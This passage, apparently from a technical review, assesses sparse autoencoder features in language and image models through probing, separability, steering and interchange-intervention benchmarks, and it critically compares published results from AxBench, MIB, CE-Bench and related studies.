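The AxBench training sets are small but clean, and SAE features might be more useful when the data is poor. If a few features capture the concept, a probe that uses only those has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of hidden dimensions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated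 the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each dataset, the researchers recorded the activation vector at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes apply logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The baselines are five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

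Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more candidates, because it would have had more chances to score well by luck. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

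They then made the data worse in three ways: they cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Flipping labels also corrupts the validation data, so for that test they compared one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the selection step chose them on up to 40 datasets. The scores are AUROCs, so the test with unequal classes measures how well a method learns from unbalanced data, not how many false alarms it gives when a concept is rare.

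SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one of eight such datasets, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but too broad for other languages.

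They also considered whether irrelevant features caused the losses on shifted data. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the eight features in a probe by how relevant their labels were, and kept only the top one. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a dataset about logical entailment. Both gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the relevant features themselves must generalise poorly.

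Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on and let both SAE probes and baselines use either the last token or the whole text. In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

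### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A second test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

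A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did worse on the shifted test set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

To test whether the choice of features caused the weaker performance, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, which includes every feature. On new examples of the same kind, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On the shifted set, it was 0.048 lower, which raises the share of pairs of positive and negative examples ranked in the wrong order from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Choosing better features could not have recovered this loss,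 because the reconstruction lacked some of the information. In AxBench, by contrast, the choice of feature explained most of the gap.

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons why the sparse probes did worse, but say their data cannot distinguish between them. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the features needed to express it. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as the real signal, in which case using few features would not help a probe avoid them. The linear probe was also already nearly perfect, so SAE probes could hardly have beaten it. The test covers only one task, and Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction because of it without similar results from other groups.

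SAE features were more useful for finding flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference, which probably helped the linear probe too, since the probe could otherwise have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They also found this flaw with an ordinary probe, by looking at which of 2.8 million tokens of other text activated the probe most.

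### SAE features against hidden dimensions

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared individual SAE features with what they call the model's neurons. These are coordinates of the residual stream after a whole layer, and the residual stream has no privileged basis. The comparison can therefore show that SAE features are better than more or less arbitrary axes, but not better than MLP neurons. AxBench and the probing studies by Kantamneni and Smith do not test single MLP neurons either.

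Their measure uses the full distribution of a unit's activations. Suppose there are k concepts, such as the topics of news articles. Let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activation on texts about concept i, and let M be the average of the k distributions. The separability score is

D = √( (H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

where H is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is a scaled version of the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on all concepts and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Suppose there are two concepts, and a unit is always either "high" or "low". If it is high on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, H(M) is 1 bit and each fᵢ has 0.47 bits, so D is √0.53, or 0.73. If the shares are 60% and 40%, D is only 0.17. A layer's score is the average over all its units.

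The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 2B on five datasets.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimensions | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 features, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,000 features, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 features, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
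| 65,000 features, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

All four SAEs scored higher than the hidden dimensions on every dataset. The same was true for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, where the hidden dimensions scored between 0.29 and 0.44 and the SAEs between 0.60 and 0.72.

One scoring rule favours SAEs, however. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from a single concept. The rule rarely applies to hidden dimensions, which are almost never exactly zero, but an SAE feature that is active on just one text scores 1 automatically. Fereidouni and colleagues describe filtering out rarely active features only in connection with their interventions. Without the rule, even a feature that detected one of four news topics perfectly would score only 0.64, because it would not distinguish the other three from one another.

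A simpler measure in the same paper gives the same ranking. For each concept, Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation and calculated how much these sets overlapped. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among hidden dimensions and 18% in the smaller SAE. This measure also puts hidden dimensions at a disadvantage, because a dimension with a large value on every token will be among the top 80 for every concept.

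### Does a larger or sparser dictionary help?

Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs separate concepts better. But in each comparison at similar sparsity, the larger SAE had fewer active features per token, so these comparisons can't distinguish the effect of size from that of sparsity. The smaller SAE with 116 active features did better than the larger one with 197 on three of the five datasets, so sparsity seems to matter about as much as size.

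This pattern did not hold for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, in a 2025 preprint of the same study by Fereidouni and colleagues. The score fell from 0.386 with 16,000 features to 0.219 with 65,000. Reducing the number of active features from 116 to 55 also lowered the score by 18%. The published version replaced the preprint's two film-review datasets with the ones for parts of speech and named entities.

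*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compares SAEs using contrasting texts. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair share a subject but differ in perspective or context. For each pair, the benchmark averages every feature's activation over each story and calculates two scores. The contrastive score is the largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two stories, after rescaling. The independence score is the largest difference between any feature's activation on this pair and its average over all the pairs. The final score is the sum of these two scores minus a quarter of a sparsity measure, which penalises SAEs with more active features.

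To check this score, Gulko and colleagues compared it with the interpretability scores in SAEBench, which require a language model as a judge. In pairs drawn from 48 SAEs, the two benchmarks agreed on which SAE was better 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the sparsity penalty, agreement was 70.1%. They chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement, so 77.3% is probably somewhat optimistic.

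Wider SAEs scored higher on CE-Bench. This is consistent with the result for separability, but it may be partly because both CE-Bench scores take the largest value over all the features, and a wider SAE has more chances to produce a large value. The largest of 4,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.6 on average, and the largest of 65,000 is about 4.3. CE-Bench does not check whether the feature with the largest difference corresponds to what distinguishes the two stories. It ranks SAEs only against other SAEs, so it cannot show whether their features are better than a difference in means or a neuron.

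Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, found that the width of the SAE made little difference to their probes, which did better when the SAE had more active features per token. Separability scores measure features one at a time, so they can improve when a concept splits into several narrow features. A probe can add those features together again, so it gains little from the split. It benefits from more active features probably because the SAE then preserves more of the original activation vector. Probes that used more features also did better in their tests. A researcher who wants one readable feature for each concept may therefore prefer a different SAE than a researcher who wants the most accurate detector.

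### What detection cannot show

A detector can succeed by using information that the model does not use. Suppose an activation vector has three numbers, the first and third are both high when a text is in French, and later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the third number detects French perfectly, but changing that number has no effect on the output. No test on labelled texts can distinguish this probe from one that uses the first number.

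A high detection score may be only weak evidence that the model uses a concept. A bag-of-words classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.914 from word counts alone, so a detector can do about as well with any activation vector that preserves which words the text contains. Billa's probes classified concepts accurately at early layers where steering had no effect. In AxBench, choosing SAE features on labelled data greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

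A model may still represent a concept that a method fails to detect. The single SAE features could not detect harmful requests, but a linear probe on the same activations did so almost perfectly.

Fereidouni and colleagues offer some evidence that better detection is associated with more selective intervention. Across their models and datasets, separability scores had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively a concept could be suppressed. But the data points include both SAEs and hidden dimensions, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between these two groups. They also intervened after the last layer, immediately before the model turns its activations into word probabilities, so there were no later layers that could fail to use the information.

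## Steering tests

A detector may rely on information that the model never uses. Steering tests address this by changing the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the text changes as intended. They are harder to score than detection tests because a steered reply can express the concept strongly and still be useless.

### How AxBench scores a steered reply

Wu and colleagues reused the concepts, models and layers from their detection test. For each concept, they drew 10 requests from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user instructions, and had the steered model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each. GPT-4o-mini rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it incorporates the concept, whether it is on the topic of the request, and whether it reads fluently. They used a separate prompt for each rating because, with a single combined prompt, the judge usually overlooked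 a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. They included fluency because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the concept and the request.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen scored steered replies by the harmonic mean of three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. In one test, they asked Gemma 2 9B how to say "good evening" in French while steering it with an SAE feature for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another test, they steered the model with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, which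 got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. Its score is therefore 0, although the ordinary mean of its ratings is 1.

A reply can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every reply that passes on all three points scores at least 1, an average of 0.2 means that at least 80% of the replies failed completely on at least one point.

The instruction rating covers only the topic, so a reply can be wrong and still score well. In one example, Wu and colleagues steered a model with an SAE feature for positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, then asked it to explain natural selection. The model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The ratings were 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

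### What the methods scored

The table gives average scores over the 500 concepts for the main methods.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned adapter (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
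| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled data | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to bring in the concept, and the researchers put it before each request. LoRA trains small extra matrices that modify the model's weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector both to detect the concept in activation vectors and, when added to them, to make the model more likely to write example replies that contain the concept.

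The difference in means beat the SAE features, but both did badly. By the reasoning above, at least 76% of the replies steered with the difference in means and at least 83% of those steered with SAE features scored zero. The gap shrank in later layers. Counting ties as half, the difference in means won on 63% of concepts at layer 10 of the smaller model and 52% at layer 31 of the larger one.

ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction and scored more than twice as high as the difference in means, so the weakness does not come from using a single direction. ReFT-r1 had an advantage because its training examples are replies that work the concept into an answer, which is what the judge rewards. Wu and colleagues computed the difference in means from the same examples, but that calculation does not take the model's output into account.

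Errors in the automatic labels also put the SAE features at a disadvantage, as in the detection test. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reported the same problem in an earlier comparison on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. One SAE feature labelled "references to coffee" seemed to represent "beans" and "coffee beans" more than "coffee". The study used prompts that could lead to almost any topic, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", but prompting still worked better than intervening on activations, which often made the text less coherent.

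### What happens as the strength rises

Wu and colleagues steered toward a concept by adding α times a direction of length 1 to the activations. They set α to a steering factor multiplied by the largest activation recorded for that concept, and tried 14 factors. As the factor rose, the instruction rating fell for every method. The concept rating rose steadily in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so large enough factors there lowered both ratings. At any given instruction rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating.

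Their sample replies from Gemma 2 9B show how narrow the useful range of steering factors can be. They used ReFT-r1 to steer towards positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, and again asked about natural selection. At a factor of 0.2, the model gave an ordinary explanation with a comparison to a children's playground. At a factor of 1.0, it described evolution as a joyful scene in a meadow, and the reply scored 1.2. At a factor of 1.2, it wrote about picnics and laughter and never mentioned natural selection.

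Because the best factor varies, Wu and colleagues chose it separately for every method and concept. They picked the factor with the highest score on five of the ten requests and reported its score on the other five. This keeps the choice from inflating the result, but five replies can be too few to identify the best factor when a method usually fails. If a direction gives an acceptable reply 20% of the time at its best factor, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five trial replies fail and the best factor looks no better than a useless one. Prompting doesn't have this problem because it has no factor to choose.

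Steering results also depend on how an SAE feature is applied. A researcher can add the feature's decoder direction or clamp the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value and leaving the other features alone. In Wu and colleagues' tests, clamping scored 0.088 on average and adding scored 0.165.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but scored only 0.098 at steering, the lowest in the table. This is probably because, as in the earlier example with sentiment and formality, the probe's weights subtract other features that overlap with the concept, so steering with them also pushes the model away from those features.

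The choice of training settings may also have lowered the probe's steering score. To save computation, Wu and colleagues chose the settings for their trained directions by how well each direction detected concepts, not by how well it steered. This could also help to explain why a vector trained only to steer, by making the example replies more likely, scored 0.912 at detection but only 0.026 at steering. The difference in means has no training settings, so the choice could not affect it.

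### Choosing SAE features by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* replied to AxBench that SAEs scored low because many features have little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mostly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mostly promote particular next words. In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 8 feature was active on words like "primary", but steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with a layer 22 feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair at moderate strength and an endless string of "hair" at high strength.

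The output score measures whether a feature promotes the words that the logit lens predicts. Computing it takes only one run of the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Output features were rare in the first half of the layers and common in the last third, and few features scored highly as both input and output features.

They first tested this score by counting how often the promoted words appeared in steered text. The count averaged 0.5 to 0.6 per text without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only the features with the highest output scores. Some of this gain is circular because the score and the count use the same list of words. The AxBench test is stronger because its judge checks the text for the concept described by the feature's label. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

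| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

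Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered features. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain was present before filtering, so that part must come from another difference in the set-up, possibly the intervention itself. Arad and colleagues scale the steering strength by the activation of the strongest feature at the time, while Wu and colleagues use the feature's own largest recorded activation.

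The filter also changes which concepts are tested. Each AxBench concept belongs to one SAE feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept, whereas the scores for the difference in means and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. In a broader sample of features from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The result is good evidence that researchers can predict which SAE features will steer, but it does not show that SAE features steer better than a difference in means towards a concept chosen in advance.

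### Concepts from tagged forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced both the concepts and the features. They matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts with their own procedure, discarded features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B towards those tags at layers 17 and 32. For several of the forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, which was 0.58 to 0.60 for this model, but still lower than the score for prompting.

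Several of their checks support the result. When they steered with 100 randomly chosen features towards the features' existing labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so their set-up did not by itself inflate the scores. The procedure also worked at layer 17, although they had tuned it only on layer 32 and seven of the eleven forums. Dropping the output score made little difference, so a feature that matches a tag in labelled text usually also steers towards that tag. This is more encouraging for interpretability than for steering, because it suggests that the right label can be found from the text alone. Sparsity also made little difference, so having too many active features per token is unlikely to be why AxBench's SAEs did badly.

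However, the procedure selects features and concepts together, so the test leaves out any tag that no feature matches well. A method that scored 1 on 50 concepts and 0 on another 450 would average 0.1 over all 500 but 1 over those 50. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on the existing labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding simpler labels better. The tags were therefore probably easier for any method, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's harder list and from different layers.

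Jørgensen and Hansen can answer part of this objection. Of the three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label. On that rating, steering with features did nearly as well as prompting for the forum tags, but not for the existing labels. Easier labels alone should have helped both methods. This is a good argument that the new labels fit their features, but it doesn't settle how SAE features compare with other methods. That would require fixing the list of concepts first, then giving the same tagged posts to every method, including the difference in means, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute.

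Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, and they present choosing a strength for each feature as a departure from it. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept. If so, the more important difference is how much data goes into the choice. Jørgensen and Hansen chose among 20 strengths using 15 replies at a time, which in the example above lowers the chance that every trial reply fails from 33% to about 4%. But their random features scored about the same as AxBench's, so a noisy choice of strength probably did not lower the scores of AxBench's SAE features much.

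The result may not carry over to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection and could not steer it well. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which is more useful for checking a label than for controlling a product.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether the SAEs with the clearest features also steer best. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The researchers measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could use a feature's label to predict which texts activate the feature, and steering with AxBench's scoring, using 100 features from each SAE.

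Kendall's rank coefficient between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, on a scale from −1 (the two rankings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. The coefficient fell to 0.18 at 160 active features and was slightly negative above 500, though each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

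Some of this weak relationship may be an artefact of the labels. An accurate label raises the interpretability score and also gives the judge the right concept to look for, so it would raise the steering score even if the feature's effect on the model stayed the same. The study also compares whole SAEs, not individual features. Jørgensen and Hansen provide more direct evidence about features. They found that features matching a tag in labelled text steered better than random ones.

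Wang and colleagues then selected features by a new criterion. They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words rose or fell. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

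They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. The comparison also somewhat favours their criterion, because they sorted the features into tiers by the size of the change and kept the tier that performed best at steering for each SAE.

Wang and colleagues found no link between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection (coefficient −0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best, but the result shows only that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. The coefficient does not compare interpretability with the score after selection, so a more interpretable SAE could still steer better. For example, if selection raised one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20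 to 0.36, the more interpretable SAE would steer better both before and after, even though its gain was 80% against 100%.

### Side effects in image models

AxBench detects side effects only if they make the reply less fluent or off topic. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure them more directly in image models, where each image has a single activation vector and known labels. They remove a concept by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along the concept's direction. They then test a classifier that uses the activations for another task, using only images that don't contain the concept. Removing an absent concept should change nothing, so they call any drop in accuracy collateral damage.

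One of their tests uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or bald. The classifier predicts whether the person is male, and the researchers remove each of the other 39 attributes in turn. The table gives averages for the image model DINOv2, with collateral damage in percentage points of accuracy. The last column gives each direction's highest cosine similarity with the direction for any other attribute.

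| Direction | Detection AUROC | Collateral damage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.82 |
| Difference in means over SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 0.84 |
| Classifier on 16 SAE features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All SAE features, weighted by AUROC | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

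The difference in means steered language models better than the probe, but here it did far more damage than the classifiers. This may be because most bald people in photographs are men, so the average difference between bald and other faces includes much of what distinguishes men from women, as the similarity column suggests. Removing it therefore harms a classifier for sex. The difference in means over SAE features was no better, but a classifier limited to 16 of those features did little damage.

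Low collateral damage can also mean that a direction does very little. The direction in the last row has the lowest damage in the table, but it is almost the same for every attribute, so it can hardly be specific to any of them. To check whether removal works, Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks that lowered the accuracy of another image model, SigLIP, then measured how much accuracy came back when they removed the watermark's direction. A score of 0 means that all the lost accuracy came back, and 1 means that none did. On two pairs of image classes, the difference in means scored 0.11 and 0.19, and the support vector machine scored 0.39 and 0.69. The support vector machine did almost no damage on faces but was much less effective than the difference in means at removing watermarks, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

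Detection scores did not predict either result. On the watermarks, a version of the first principal component that uses pairs of images with and without the watermark had the best removal scores (0.04 and 0.15), but its detection F1 was only 0.51 and 0.54. These tests removed concepts at the final layer of image models, so they do not measure how much damage the same methods do when they add a concept to a language model's text.

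### Errors of AI judges and keyword scorers

Because the harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero, one mistaken zero gives a good reply a score of zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that expressed the concept, or something close to it, but got 0 for it. For example, steering towards Spain made the model write a code example with Spanish comments. Steering towards cavalry made it mention a horse in an answer about a chicken, and steering towards ornithology made it describe Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches.

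Such errors could affect some methods more than others. A prompt usually makes the model mention a concept openly, while an SAE feature may bring in something related, which the judge is more likely to miss. Jørgensen and Hansen also had Danish undergraduates rate replies. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some points, but the trial was small and showed no clear bias for or against any method.

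One of the sample replies that Wu and colleagues published also has puzzling ratings. It talks about picnics and laughter and never mentions natural selection, but it scores 0 for the concept of enjoyable experiences and 2 for following the instruction, the reverse of what one would expect. The reply at a steering factor of 0.2 has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error in the paper rather than a mistake by the judge.

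Counting keywords avoids the judge's errors but ignores whether the text makes sense. The string of "hair" from Arad and colleagues' test would get a higher count than the fluent sentence about the girl. They therefore divided the count by the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Repetitive text can still have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so they also discarded any steering strength that produced more than three of the promoted words per text on average. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, reported that changing a small number of neurons harmed fluency less than shifting the whole residual stream, and that a keyword scorer miscounted some broken text.

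## Ablation and interchange tests

The result of a steering test depends on the steering strength the researcher chooses and on how a judge rates the text. Ablation and interchange tests depend on neither. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of the model's internal state to zero or to its average value and measures how much the output changes. In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the researcher replaces that part with the value it takes on another prompt. That value determines the size of the change to the internal state, and the researcher can say in advance what the new output should be.

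### Swapping a single variable

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the idea with addition. To work out 17 + 25 on paper, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries the one, and gets 42. Suppose we think a language model does the same and stores the carry in a certain part of an activation vector. We run the model on 17 + 25 (the base prompt) and on 30 + 47 (the source prompt), which involves no carry. Then we run it on 17 + 25 again, but replace that part of the vector with the same part from the 30 + 47 run. If we are right, the model should answer 32. An answer of 42 would mean the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean the swap carried over the whole answer.

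Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the pencil-and-paper algorithm's answer after the same change. Mueller and colleagues leave out prompts the model gets wrong without intervention.

The swapped part can be a set of hidden dimensions, a set of SAE features or a direction. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation vector is

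h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

where h_b comes from the base prompt and h_s from the source prompt. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. For several perpendicular directions, the researcher adds one such term for each.

The choice of pairs matters as much as it does for a difference in means. In half of the addition pairs, the source is a random sum. In the other half, the carry always differs, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Without the carry, 17 + 75 should give 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a method that copied the answer instead of the carry would pass. It would fail on nearly all the random pairs, so its overall accuracy would be about 50%. A method that did nothing would score about 25%, because the carry is the same in about half of the random pairs.

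A good swap also leaves other concepts unchanged. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, tests this with facts about cities. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of Paris's country with that of Tokyo's, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. RAVEL's cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source city's value. Its isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two. Changing nothing scores 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, while copying everything from the source city scores at most 100 and 0, so neither averages more than 50.

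Mueller and colleagues include RAVEL's cities in MIB but report a single accuracy. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so making no intervention again scores about 50%. *PLOT* (2026) argues against mixing pairs that should change the output with pairs that should not, because a method that has learned nothing can score well if many pairs should leave the output unchanged. It tests each method on the two kinds of pair separately, and its main accuracy figures are averages over both.

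### Distributed alignment search and its competitors

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions to swap. It starts with a few random perpendicular directions. For each training pair, it swaps the values along them, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to make that answer more likely.

DAS therefore learns from contrasting inputs, as a difference in means does, but instead of only averaging activations, it optimises its directions using the model's behaviour after the intervention. DAS can also use many directions. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions (288 in Gemma 2 2B) for each fact about a city, and half of them (1,152) for the answer to a multiple-choice question.

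They compared DAS with methods that choose among existing units: the hidden dimensions of the residual stream, its principal components, or the features of publicly available SAEs. For each kind of unit, they trained a mask to select which units to swap, using the same expected answers as DAS, so the SAE features also benefited from labelled data. As a baseline, they swapped the whole activation vector.

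The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter the model should output. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source prompt labels them E, Z, F and L and the third is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "C", and swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer "F".

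The table gives interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers. In each cell, the first number is for Gemma 2 2B and the second for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task and variable | DAS | Hidden dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, answer | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
| Easy science questions, position | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
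| Questions about colours, answer | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
| Questions about colours, position | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| City's continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| City's country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| City's language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
| Carry in addition | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

DAS did best everywhere except on the carry in Gemma, and SAE features did worse than hidden dimensions in every row, by 1 to 14 points. The methods' scores are close together only on addition in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues judge every method to be at chance, possibly because Gemma splits numbers into single digits. On addition in Llama, DAS leads by 7 points, but this is weak evidence that it found the carry. It worked on pairs in which the carry always differs and failed completely on random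 pairs, so Mueller and colleagues think it probably found the tens digit of the answer. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures.

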